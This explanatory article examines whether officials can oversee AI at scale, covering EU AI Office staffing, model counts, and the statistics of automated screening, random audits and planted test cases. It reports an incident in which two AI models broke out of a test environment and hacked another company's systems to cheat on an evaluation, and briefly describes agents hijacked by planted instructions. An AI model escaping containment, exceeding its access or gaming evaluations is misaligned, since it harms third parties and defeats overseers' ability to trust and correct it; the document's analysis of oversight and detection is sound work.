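# Can human officials oversee AI at scale? Capacity, automated triage and proposals for larger oversight institutions

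## The things to be watched and the meaning of triage

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch an AI developer or an AI system closely enough to notice a problem, and have the authority to get it corrected. Rules on AI rely on it nearly everywhere. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) find it in the European Union's AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST and the AI principles of the OECD, and criticise such texts for leaving the term vague. Overseers include officials, who work for public bodies, and reviewers employed by companies. Both groups are small relative to what they have to watch, so software increasingly sorts the material before a person sees any of it. This sorting is called automated triage, after the practice in emergency wards of deciding which patients a doctor sees first.

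### Developers, models, deployments, exchanges

The amount of oversight work depends on what one counts. A developer is a company or laboratory, such as ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, that builds AI models. Under the AI Act, the European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. The office relies on the companies it supervises for much of its expertise, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*.

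A model is a trained system that answers questions or carries out tasks, and other firms build products on it. Developers are the main watchers of their own models, although government institutes in several countries also test them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example. While a limited group inside the company was using a model built for long tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access.

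A deployment is one AI system that one organisation puts to use for one purpose, and overseeing just one can involve many people. In Utah, the health technology company Doctronic runs an AI that renews routine prescriptions for $4 each. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) and the state's licensing division allow this under a 12-month agreement with the company. The office cannot grant such an agreement without working with the agency that regulates the industry, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. A physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that about 10% of prescriptions, drawn at random, go to a safety review, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Even so, the state's medical licensing board wanted the pilot closed. The company answered that physicians oversee every prescription in the first phase,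 according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*.

An exchange is one conversation with an AI system, or one run of messages and actions by an AI agent, a program that carries out a multi-step task largely on its own. Usually only the company that runs the system can watch these exchanges. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses its own models to search real conversations for cases where the user's response suggests that the AI did something wrong. Sometimes the organisation using the system reads the exchanges. In the study behind *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors reviewed records of students' chats with an AI and gave structured feedback on its answers.

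A developer may offer several models, each model can be used in a great many deployments, and a busy deployment produces exchanges all day. Watching one level does not replace watching another, since an inspector who finds a developer's procedures in good order still does not know what a chatbot told a particular patient.

### Oversight, control and the place of the person

Manheim and Homewood distinguish oversight from control, which people often confuse, by purpose. Control prevents a failure, so it has to act before or while the system runs. One example is a sandbox, a sealed environment that an agent cannot leave. Oversight finds a failure, gets it repaired, or gives someone a reason to avoid the next one, and it mostly works afterwards or at the level of policy. A bank exercises control when it blocks a fraudulent payment, and oversight when it finds the payment the next morning and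 reverses it.

The boundary between a system and its oversight depends on how one defines the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with an inspector at the end, which can be seen either as a machine under human oversight or as a single system that includes a human. They also stress that oversight can prevent harm only when some means of control is available. An alarm, for example, helps only if somebody can stop the machine.

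Not all regulators draw the line between oversight and control there. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, focuses its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) on real-time oversight, when an operator can still step in before an output takes effect. Manheim and Homewood would class part of that as control.

In the field's jargon, someone who approves each decision is "in the loop", someone who monitors and can intervene is "on the loop", and someone who sets objectives and reviews overall results is "over the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, find these spatial terms unhelpful and distinguish between a gate and a switch. At a gate, nothing happens until the person acts, while a switch lets the person redirect or stop a system that runs by itself. They point to a well-known scale of automation on which, at level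 five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto. Although the two levels are adjacent on the scale, Baum and Laux see a change in kind between them, because a person who does nothing blocks the machine at level five and lets it proceed at level six.

They also argue that oversight in the legal sense belongs with the switch. Someone who has to click "approve" on every case is part of the process, and if they click without judging, they aren't overseeing anything. The distinction also affects workload, because the work at a gate grows with every decision the system makes, while one person at a switch can, in principle, oversee many decisions.

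*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies weaknesses in each position. Approving every decision is the strongest check but also the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping as the volume grows. Monitoring is more efficient but depends on vigilance, which fades. Reviewing overall results works at scale but detects harm to individuals late. The same work therefore recommends combining the three, with review at the top when an organisation approves the system, monitoring in daily use, and approval of single decisions only above a certain value or where they affect vulnerable people.

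Human approval is hardest to maintain for AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, states that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them. It proposes that people make decisions at set points, which operators choose based on how risky and reversible an action is. It also relays a warning from the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity that users get used to confirmation prompts and begin to approve them without scrutiny.

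An approval gate is also meaningless if the agent asks only after it has done something irreversible. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, the person has then been notified but controls nothing. The person asked is commonly the agent's own user, who wants the task finished but is also supposed to guard against harm. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) addresses this double role.

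### What a reviewer needs

None of these positions provides much oversight if the person in it lacks evidence, time, skill or authority. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories with different levels of support. Every case nominally had a human supervisor, a client adviser who could override the result. But the EDPS reports that advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and that the system presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

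The need for evidence is the easiest to underrate. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) break it into parts: the relevant information has to reach the overseer in time, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Even a complete log can fail to meet these conditions if the warning signs are scattered across several systems.

To give overseers enough time and authority, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during oversight work, and a formal right to halt the entire system without fear of reprisal. To check their skill, it recommends that organisations periodically test how operators decide without the machine's help. Such tests might be necessary because, as the World Economic Forum commentary explains, people stay competent through practice,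 and the AI has taken over the work that gave them that practice. A lawyer who spends two years checking AI-drafted contracts may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out.

Article 14 of the AI Act turns several of these needs into law. It applies to high-risk systems, a category that includes AI in certain regulated products and in sensitive uses such as hiring. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated to July 2026, the provider must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people to whom the organisation using the system gives this task must be able to:

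- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The people overseeing a system must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must confirm the match before anyone acts on it, except in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. According to the annotated *Article 14*, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III of the EU AI Act and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

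Baum and Laux read the article as requiring a working way to intervene and a person prepared to use it. They think this may protect people better than the EU's older data protection rule against decisions "based solely on automated processing", which a perfunctory human check can satisfy. Manheim and Homewood are more critical. They think the Act asserts that oversight works without offering evidence, and leaves standards bodies to decide what oversight means.

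On either reading, Article 14 concerns one high-risk system and the people who oversee it. It sets no limit on how many systems a person may oversee and no minimum time for reviewing a case. It also does not address the workload of a regulator who has to find out whether such arrangements work across a whole market.

### The path of one item

Triage is used when there is too much for people to read. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write messages that impersonate a bank and trick its customers into giving up their passwords. The company runs a screen, which is software that checks exchanges for signs of misuse. If this exchange looks suspicious enough, the screen attaches a flag, a mark that sends it to a reviewer. Social media companies have worked this way for years, and the EDPS notes that their moderators have to assess flagged material within seconds. The chatbot company's reviewer may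 decide that the flag was a mistake, close the account, or escalate the item, which means passing it to someone with more authority or to an outside body such as the police.

Variations on this path are common. Some triage software shows reviewers every item but puts the most serious ones at the top of the queue. Agents can also be screened while they run. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes letting an agent work alone until a trigger makes it stop and wait for a person. The triggers are touching sensitive data, attempting something irreversible and falling below a set level of confidence.

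A few terms describe how well such an arrangement works. Coverage is the share of all activity that reaches the screen. If our fraudster had downloaded a model and run it on a private computer, the request would never have reached the developer's screen. Manheim and Homewood note that developers generally have no oversight of openly released chatbots once others deploy them. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful or unlawful, whether or not anyone notices them.

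Sensitivity is the share of bad items that the screen flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad. People often confuse sensitivity with precision, but low sensitivity means that bad items slip through, while low precision means that reviewers spend their time on false alarms.

A reviewer who sees only flagged items can estimate a screen's precision fairly well but learns almost nothing about its sensitivity, because the items it missed never reach the reviewer. Random audits address this by having people review items drawn by chance, including some that the screen passed as clean. Utah's plan to sample a tenth of prescriptions is one such audit. The EDPS checklist likewise recommends sampling decision logs at a fixed rate, such as 10%, and including different kinds of outcome. An audit can also find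 problems that even a well-designed screen is likely to overlook. For example, OpenAI searches for conversations in which the user's response points to a fault, but this will presumably work less well for faults that the user never noticed.

Even an audit is limited by the competence of its reader. Manheim and Homewood remark that a further review can make up for human slips, but not for reviewers who lack the understanding to recognise a given type of failure.

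A regulator can hope to know every large developer by name, but nobody expects it to read every exchange with an AI. Where can people watch every case, where can they watch only a selection, and who or what makes the selection?

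## How many AI systems there are and how many officials watch them

The companies that build the largest AI models are few enough for officials to know each one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, lists 33 models, built by 12 developers, that it estimates took at least 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, and the total used in training roughly indicates how capable a model is. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, and places extra duties on its developer.

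OpenAI built eight of the 33 models on the list, Google six and Anthropic five, so an official who knew those three companies well would know more than half of the models.

### Large models, now and in forecasts

The figure of 33 is uncertain. Developers often don't disclose their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it from a model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models with known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. It also names 22 models that it believes fall below the threshold but cannot rule out, so the range is 33 to 55.

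The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the true total is almost certainly higher by now. Epoch AI counts large training runs, so it doesn't separately list the many variants that developers and others build from one run. It expects the AI Act to treat variants similarly, unless they significantly change the original model's risk.

The official list of models with systemic risk depends mainly on what developers report, so officials do not have to make such estimates for every model themselves. Under Article 52 of the Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the condition for systemic risk, or once the developer knows that it will. If the Commission learns of such a model that no developer has reported, it can designate it as having systemic risk, according to the text on the European Commission's AI Act service desk.

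*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, many more than today. California's AI safety law, SB 53, sets a higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Brookings reports a concern that companies will stay just below one of these thresholds.

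Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 models would exceed the higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP, by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The first model Epoch AI placed above that threshold was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. The projection combines several trends, including spending on the largest training run, hardware prices and the number of notable models released each year. Depending on the assumptions about investment and competition, the 2027 figure ranges from about 10 to about 80. That range is wide for a forecast less than two years ahead, so the middle value is a poor basis for planning an oversight office.

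The projection covers only "notable" models, a category that includes highly cited, widely used and record-setting ones. This restriction makes little difference to the count of models trained with the most compute, but a large difference at lower levels. At the time of the forecast, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and it classed only 156 of them as notable. Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, passed two million entries in 2025. Most are small and many are adaptations of one another, so the total is a poor guide to how much there is to supervise. Even so, the number of models would make a regulator's task different in kind if it dropped the compute threshold.

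### Deployments, conversations and agents

A deployment leaves a public trace only where some rule demands it. The registers that exist are surprisingly short:

- US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in their combined inventory for 2024, and marked 227 of them as likely to affect people's rights or safety.
- The US Food and Drug Administration's list of AI-enabled medical devices had more than 1,200 entries by July 2025.
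- The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025.

None of these sources comes close to a full count of AI deployments. The federal inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The American device list counts products, and one product may be deployed separately in hundreds of hospitals. China's register covers services that are open to the public and can influence opinion, so it excludes companies' internal tools. There is usually no register for a chatbot that a firm connects to its customer records.

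Exchanges are more numerous by several orders of magnitude. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues reported that about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. That is roughly 2.6 billion a day for one company's consumer service, excluding rival chatbots and the business customers who reach OpenAI's models through their own software. The figure is a count from OpenAI's internal data rather than a survey estimate, but it is well over a year old and covers messages, not conversations.

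Agents can't be counted reliably because one agent may start several copies of itself to work on parts of a task and close them minutes later. Some people would count that as one agent and others as six. Runs would be a better unit, but the companies that operate the agents hold the logs needed to count them.

### Staff at the EU AI Office

Published figures for the number of officials at the EU AI Office range from 36 to more than 140 within a few months of 2026, mostly because the sources counted different things.

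In spring 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them, most with technical backgrounds, worked in its AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office had grown from about 85 staff in December 2024, when about 30 worked on the AI Act, according to European Business Review. An undated European Commission page puts the total at more than 125. It also says that the office promotes European AI companies and represents the EU's approach abroad, so many of its staff do not supervise anyone.

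Two units do most of the enforcement, one for regulation and compliance and the other for AI safety. Together they employed 71 people at the end of July 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a figure for only one unit, 36 staff who evaluate models. In late September, the New York Times put the safety unit at about 40 people, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The last two figures may differ because of vacancies or because some sources leave out support staff. The total of 71 is the most useful for comparison with the number of models, although these people also write guidelines and answer questions from companies.

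The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) announces about 40 new contract posts in the two units during 2027, if the budget allows. The posts are for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, on contracts that start at one year and can run to six. The operations staff's tasks include "triaging incoming communications", so the office already expects to receive more than its staff can read. At the end of July, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) that the office was adding 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. This may well be the same expansion, so adding the two numbers together could count the same people twice.

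If all 40 posts are new and filled, and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, reports that Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommended at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called for over 200 people in the two units by the end of 2025. Seven months after that date, they had about a third as many. His benchmark was the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which Virkkunen had promised to expand to 200 people. Both targets are judgements about what the work requires. Neither is based on a measured caseload, because the office had no enforcement cases in 2024 and 2025.

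Limited money and slow hiring procedures have also held back the AI Office's growth. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compared the office's €46.5 million with the £100 million that Britain's AI Security Institute started with. At least two people left Brussels for the British institute in 2025. That November, MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan to hire 53 more people, partly to bring more of the Act's enforcement to Brussels and partly to run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out systems under supervision. Some of the new staff will therefore take on new duties and will not reduce the number of models per official.

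### What the office could do from August 2026

Until 2 August 2026 the AI Office could only ask developers to cooperate. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. Its evaluations can include the source code, and it can appoint outside experts to carry them out, as Christoph explains. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

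The AI Office used the first of these powers quickly. On 24 August it sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the office still prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and uses formal powers when those fail. Dialogue is presumably less work for a small staff than a legal case, because officials don't have to extract answers that a company volunteers, but it makes them depend more on the company's account of itself.

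The firm also notes that developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models into compliance if they put them on the market before August 2025. Nearly all of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list belong to this group, because the list stops at about mid-2025. In its first year of enforcement, the office can therefore fully pursue only newer models, almost none of which are on the list.

The Act also makes the office responsible for overseeing some deployed systems. The office enforces the rules on prohibited practices and on transparency, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine, for systems whose provider also built the underlying model. It also oversees systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These systems are few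 but include the most heavily used in the world. ChatGPT, for example, runs on OpenAI's own models, and the Commission has designated it a very large online search engine, according to Uuk's newsletter.

### National authorities and offices outside the EU

National authorities oversee most other deployments in Europe, and governments were slow to set them up. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of a single contact point for market surveillance, although the deadline was August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The notice is a formality, and a country may have capable inspectors without having filed it, but a government that has not chosen a contact point has probably not finished hiring.

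National staff would be hard to count in any case, because most countries are spreading the work across existing regulators, as the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap* describes, though Poland has opted for a new one. A product safety inspector who spends one day a week on AI might be counted as one official, a fifth of one, or none. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports both these authorities and the AI Office. National authorities have to request its advice, according to the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026). The panel's members are advisers and do not handle cases.

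These authorities have time to prepare, because the rules for high-risk systems, which will create most of their work, start in December 2027 at the earliest.

By its own account, the British institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, more than both of the EU's enforcement units had a year later. It tests advanced models and publishes research but cannot fine developers. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also began as a testing body that relies on agreements with companies. Such staff are not overseers in the full sense, because oversight includes the authority to have a problem corrected. They may still find problems that an enforcement office would miss.

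In the United States, states hold much of the legal authority over AI developers. Under California's SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and its attorney general can seek penalties. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, provides for an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services. Brookings argues that California's law is in practice a national standard, since most major AI companies operate there and are unlikely to run a separate safety regime for each state. If so, a few officials in Sacramento oversee developers on behalf of people across the country.

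### Officials per developer, model, deployment and exchange

The table below compares these figures. The first three rows use actual or recommended staff numbers from the EU. The last two use a hypothetical staff of 1,000 officials, about fourteen times the number now in the AI Office's two enforcement units.

| Unit | How many | Officials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP | 12 | 71 (July 2026) | About 6 officials per developer |
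| Models above 10^25 FLOP, to mid-2025 | 33 to 55 | 71 (July 2026) | 1.3 to 2.2 officials per model |
| The same, forecast for the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 | 160 (recommended for 2030) | 0.5 to 1.6 officials per model |
| Deployments, supposing there are a million | 1,000,000 | 1,000 (imagined) | Under 2 hours a year per deployment |
| ChatGPT conversations in one day, at ten messages each | About 260 million | 1,000 (imagined) | About 0.04% read |

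Six officials per developer is a small team, but it can read a company's safety documents, follow up on the answers and remember what the company promised last year. Large developers will need more than six officials and small ones fewer. The average also depends on which companies count as developers. Transformer counted 27 signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, though not all of them build models of this size. With 27 companies, the average drops to between two and three officials each.

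The ratio for models is tighter, and it is forecast to worsen even with the staff that Pour Demain recommends. That comparison favors the regulator, because it sets staff for 2030 against models for 2028. But the model totals are cumulative, so they include models that developers have since retired. Successive models from one company also share much of their documentation, so an official who has examined one version of Claude or Gemini can reuse some of that work for the next.

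The number of officials needed to oversee deployments depends mainly on which deployments they need to examine. Suppose an official spends a full working week on each system and works 45 weeks a year. The roughly 1,700 uses in the US federal inventory would then occupy 38 people, and the 227 that agencies marked as affecting rights or safety would occupy five, which a government could afford. If a million businesses each had one deployment, reviewing them all would take more than 22,000 officials, who would spend most of their time on systems that sort invoices or suggest replies to emails. Most deployments need no official's attention, so a low ratio of officials to deployments is not in itself a sign of failure, but it becomes one if nobody can tell which deployments do need attention.

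Even a much larger budget would not let officials read every exchange with an AI system. At five minutes per conversation, an official who reads for eight hours without a break gets through 96, and 1,000 officials get through 96,000. One company's chatbot handled 2.6 billion messages a day in July 2025. Assuming ten messages per conversation, that is about 260 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 officials could read about one in 2,700. Reading them all would take about 2.7 million officials. If conversations are longer than assumed, there are fewer of them, but each takes longer to read. An agent that has worked on software for a day leaves a record that no one could judge in five minutes.

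Nobody proposes that officials should read private conversations on this scale, and privacy is a good reason to prevent it. The calculation matters because some harms are visible only in the conversations themselves. Officials depend on the company's own screening, users or journalists to learn about those harms.

### Access and jurisdiction

Even a large staff of officials can be denied access to the models it oversees. The parliamentary question that produced Virkkunen's staff figures followed the news about Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, and was about whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on such systems. Anthropic had offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the AI Office, but at that point the choice was the company's. Stan reported that the office was struggling to get access to some frontier models shortly before its powers took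 effect. The office can now insist on access, and that power probably added more to its capacity than another dozen staff would have.

However, they do not reach everywhere. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on an evaluation. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post. According to the New York Times report that Uuk summarises, the case was also legally unclear, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Doubling the safety unit would not have changed that, though it might have helped officials understand the incident once they had heard of it.

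To learn of problems sooner, the AI Office has opened a complaint tool for the public, a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with AI companies, and another for businesses that build on someone else's model. Reports from these outsiders help officials decide where to look. The channels cost little and can reveal facts that no document request would uncover, but they work only if people notice a problem, know that it may be unlawful and find the right place to report it.

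### New York City's check on hiring tools

New York City has tried to enforce an AI law for longer than most governments, and state auditors have checked the results. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints.

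The department received only two complaints in about two years, according to an audit the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. Job applicants who never hear back have little way of knowing that software made the decision, let alone whether anyone tested it for bias. The city's 311 helpline was also unreliable, and three quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools did not reach the department.

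The department had also examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases. An auditor's finding is not a legal ruling, and some of these cases might turn out not to be violations once the employer has explained itself. But even if half of them did, the city would have missed most of the violations at companies it had already examined.

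These figures cover one city and a small set of firms, so they do not give a general rate at which regulators miss violations. They do show two problems that a count of officials does not distinguish. Officials did not check most employers in New York, and they noticed few of the violations at the 32 companies they did check. A larger staff making the same kind of check would have covered more companies but might not have recognised a larger share of the violations.

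## The arithmetic of screening, sampling and limited review

A thousand officials could read about one in 2,700 of the conversations that a single chatbot has in a day. To catch harm in individual conversations, they would need software to choose most of what they read. How much this helps depends on how rare harmful conversations are, how often the software flags harmless ones, and how many conversations officials can review. Some of these quantities are hard to measure.

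### Flags and precision

Suppose N items pass through a screen in a day. A share p of them is bad (the base rate). The screen flags a share s of the bad items (its sensitivity) and a share f of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). Then:

flags = N[ps + (1 − p)f]

precision = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

The second formula does not include N, so a busier service gets more flags, but the same proportion of them is correct as long as the base rate stays the same.

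A hypothetical company handles a billion exchanges a day, 100 of them bad. Its screen has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it flags 95 of the bad exchanges and about a million harmless ones. Only about one flag in 10,500 is correct. If each reviewer checks 80 flags a day, or one every six minutes, the company needs about 12,500 reviewers, and each will see a bad exchange about once every 130 working days.

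This screen is reasonably good, since it wrongly flags only one harmless exchange in a thousand. Its precision is low because bad exchanges are so rare. If 100,000 of the billion exchanges were bad, nearly 9% of its flags would be correct. With only 100 bad exchanges, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in ten million before half of the flags were correct.

The invented rates are, if anything, too optimistic. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a current screen that catches 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses when its threshold is set to flag at most 5% of safe items. Five per cent of a billion is 50 million false flags, enough work for 625,000 reviewers. Everyday traffic may contain fewer borderline cases than a test set, which would reduce the number of false flags, but it would have to be fifty times lower to match the example.

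Test results can hide this problem. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, looked at eleven evaluations of software that detects hijacked agents. An agent is hijacked when it obeys instructions an attacker has planted in, say, an email it reads. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, a far larger share than a security team is likely to meet in practice.

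The three researchers then tested detectors. One of them ranked a hijacked run above a clean one about 88% of the time, but when 2% of runs were hijacked, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. By changing only the share of harmless runs that resembled attacks, the researchers could move its precision from 3.9% to 11.7%. A company therefore can't assume that a false-positive rate from someone else's traffic will hold for its own. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test for AI monitors, addresses part of the problem by calculating precision at a base rate that is realistic for actual use.

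Most screens give each item a score, and the company decides how high the score must be to trigger a flag. A higher threshold produces fewer false flags and more misses. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats the capacity of the review queue as part of this decision. A company with 100 reviewers can handle 8,000 flags a day, so it has to set a threshold that produces about that many and accept the resulting sensitivity.

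### Adding a second screen

The invented company could also run a slower and more expensive screen on the million flagged exchanges, and send people only what both screens flag. Suppose this second screen has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That leaves about 1,000 false flags and 85 or 86 of the bad exchanges, few enough for 14 reviewers to read them all. But the two screens together miss 14 or 15 bad exchanges each day, up from five with the single screen.

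That calculation assumes that the two screens make mistakes independently, but they probably don't. The harmless exchanges that reach the second screen are unusual, because the first has already flagged them by mistake. They might be crime novels, questions from toxicologists or security training material. If the second screen tends to flag the same kinds of material and passes on 5% of the false flags, people receive about 50,000 of them, and the company needs roughly 630 reviewers.

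| Arrangement | Flags for people per day | Bad exchanges among them | Reviewers | Bad exchanges missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | About 1,000,000 | 95 | 12,500 | 5 |
| Two screens, independent mistakes | About 1,090 | 85 or 86 | 14 | 14 or 15 |
| Two screens, second passes on 5% of false flags | About 50,100 | 85 or 86 | 630 | 14 or 15 |

So the number of staff a company will need depends on the second screen's false-positive rate on the first screen's false flags. Its rate on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to staffing. The company can easily measure the rate on false flags, because it has plenty of them and needs to run only a few thousand through the second screen.

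A small experiment suggests that the overlap can be large. In *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a single AI model wrongly flagged 15.9% of safe items, and a system that took repeated judgements from several model-based reviewers wrongly flagged 9.5%. About 60% of the false flags remained, compared with 0.1% in the example. The test had only 161 items and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the 60% figure is very rough. Even so, asking similar models the same question again clearly does not provide an independent second screen. A screen that looks at different evidence, such as the account's history, is more likely to make different mistakes.

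A company that worries more about misses can send reviewers everything that either screen flags. If the screens' mistakes were independent, together they would miss only 0.5% of bad exchanges, but reviewers would receive about two million flags a day. Overlapping mistakes make this arrangement less effective too, because a bad exchange that gets past one screen may well get past the other.

### Random audits

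A random audit of the items that a screen passed as clean can put an upper limit on how much the screen misses. If a share m of those items is bad, the chance that a random sample of n contains no bad ones is (1 − m)^n, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/n. So if reviewers check n items and find none bad, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 3/n of the passed items are bad. The limit is 1% after 300 clean reviews and 0.1% after 3,000.

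Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, applied this rule to Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found six that touched on suicide or self-harm. Ash pointed the user to crisis resources in all six. With no failures in 600 conversations, the researchers put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3/600, or 0.5%.

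The limit is correct, but it applies to all conversations, and 594 of them gave the chatbot no opportunity to fail. Only six tested the safeguard. The safeguard worked in all six, but at the same level of confidence, that result is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 40% among conversations that test it.

Stamatis and colleagues also used an AI model to narrow the search. It flagged 800 of 20,000 conversations as possible cases of suicide risk or self-harm, and clinicians read the 344 that Ash's own safety classifier had not detected. They confirmed 80 cases, and in three of them the user had received no crisis resources. This found far more cases per hour of reading than a random sample would have, but it could not find a case that both the model and the classifier had missed. One user, for example, had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm, and the classifier did not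 flag later messages written only in that code.

The researchers also looked for misses in one batch by following up 318 conversations that the judge had flagged in only one or two of its four runs, too few to count under the later rule. Clinicians read those that the safety classifier had not detected and found no failures. Sampling just below the threshold is sensible when missed items tend to fall there, but it doesn't help with items that the software rates as entirely harmless.

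Random audits are good at measuring common failures but nearly useless for measuring rare ones. In the invented company, 14 or 15 bad exchanges in a billion get through both screens. To have a 95% chance of catching even one, people would have to read about 200 million exchanges, which is 2.5 million days of work for one person. About 30,000 random reviews, or 375 days of one person's work, would very probably reveal a fault that affects one exchange in 10,000. Such a fault would affect 100,000 of this company's exchanges every day, and one correction to the model might fix them all.

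### Planted test cases

If bad items are too rare to find by chance, the company can write exchanges that it knows to be bad, slip them into the ordinary traffic and count how many the screen flags. A thousand planted cases are enough to measure a sensitivity of 95% to within about 1.4 percentage points. If the planted cases continue into the review queue, the company can also check whether reviewers recognise them as bad, which neither the formulas nor the 3/n rule can guarantee.

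*Counting the Bandages* (2026) used planted errors to test an AI model that checked AI-written summaries of company accounts. Each faulty summary contained one wrong figure of a known kind, such as a number from an earlier period or one with two digits transposed. This made it possible to score the checker exactly, but the method is limited because a planted set contains only the kinds of error its designers thought of.

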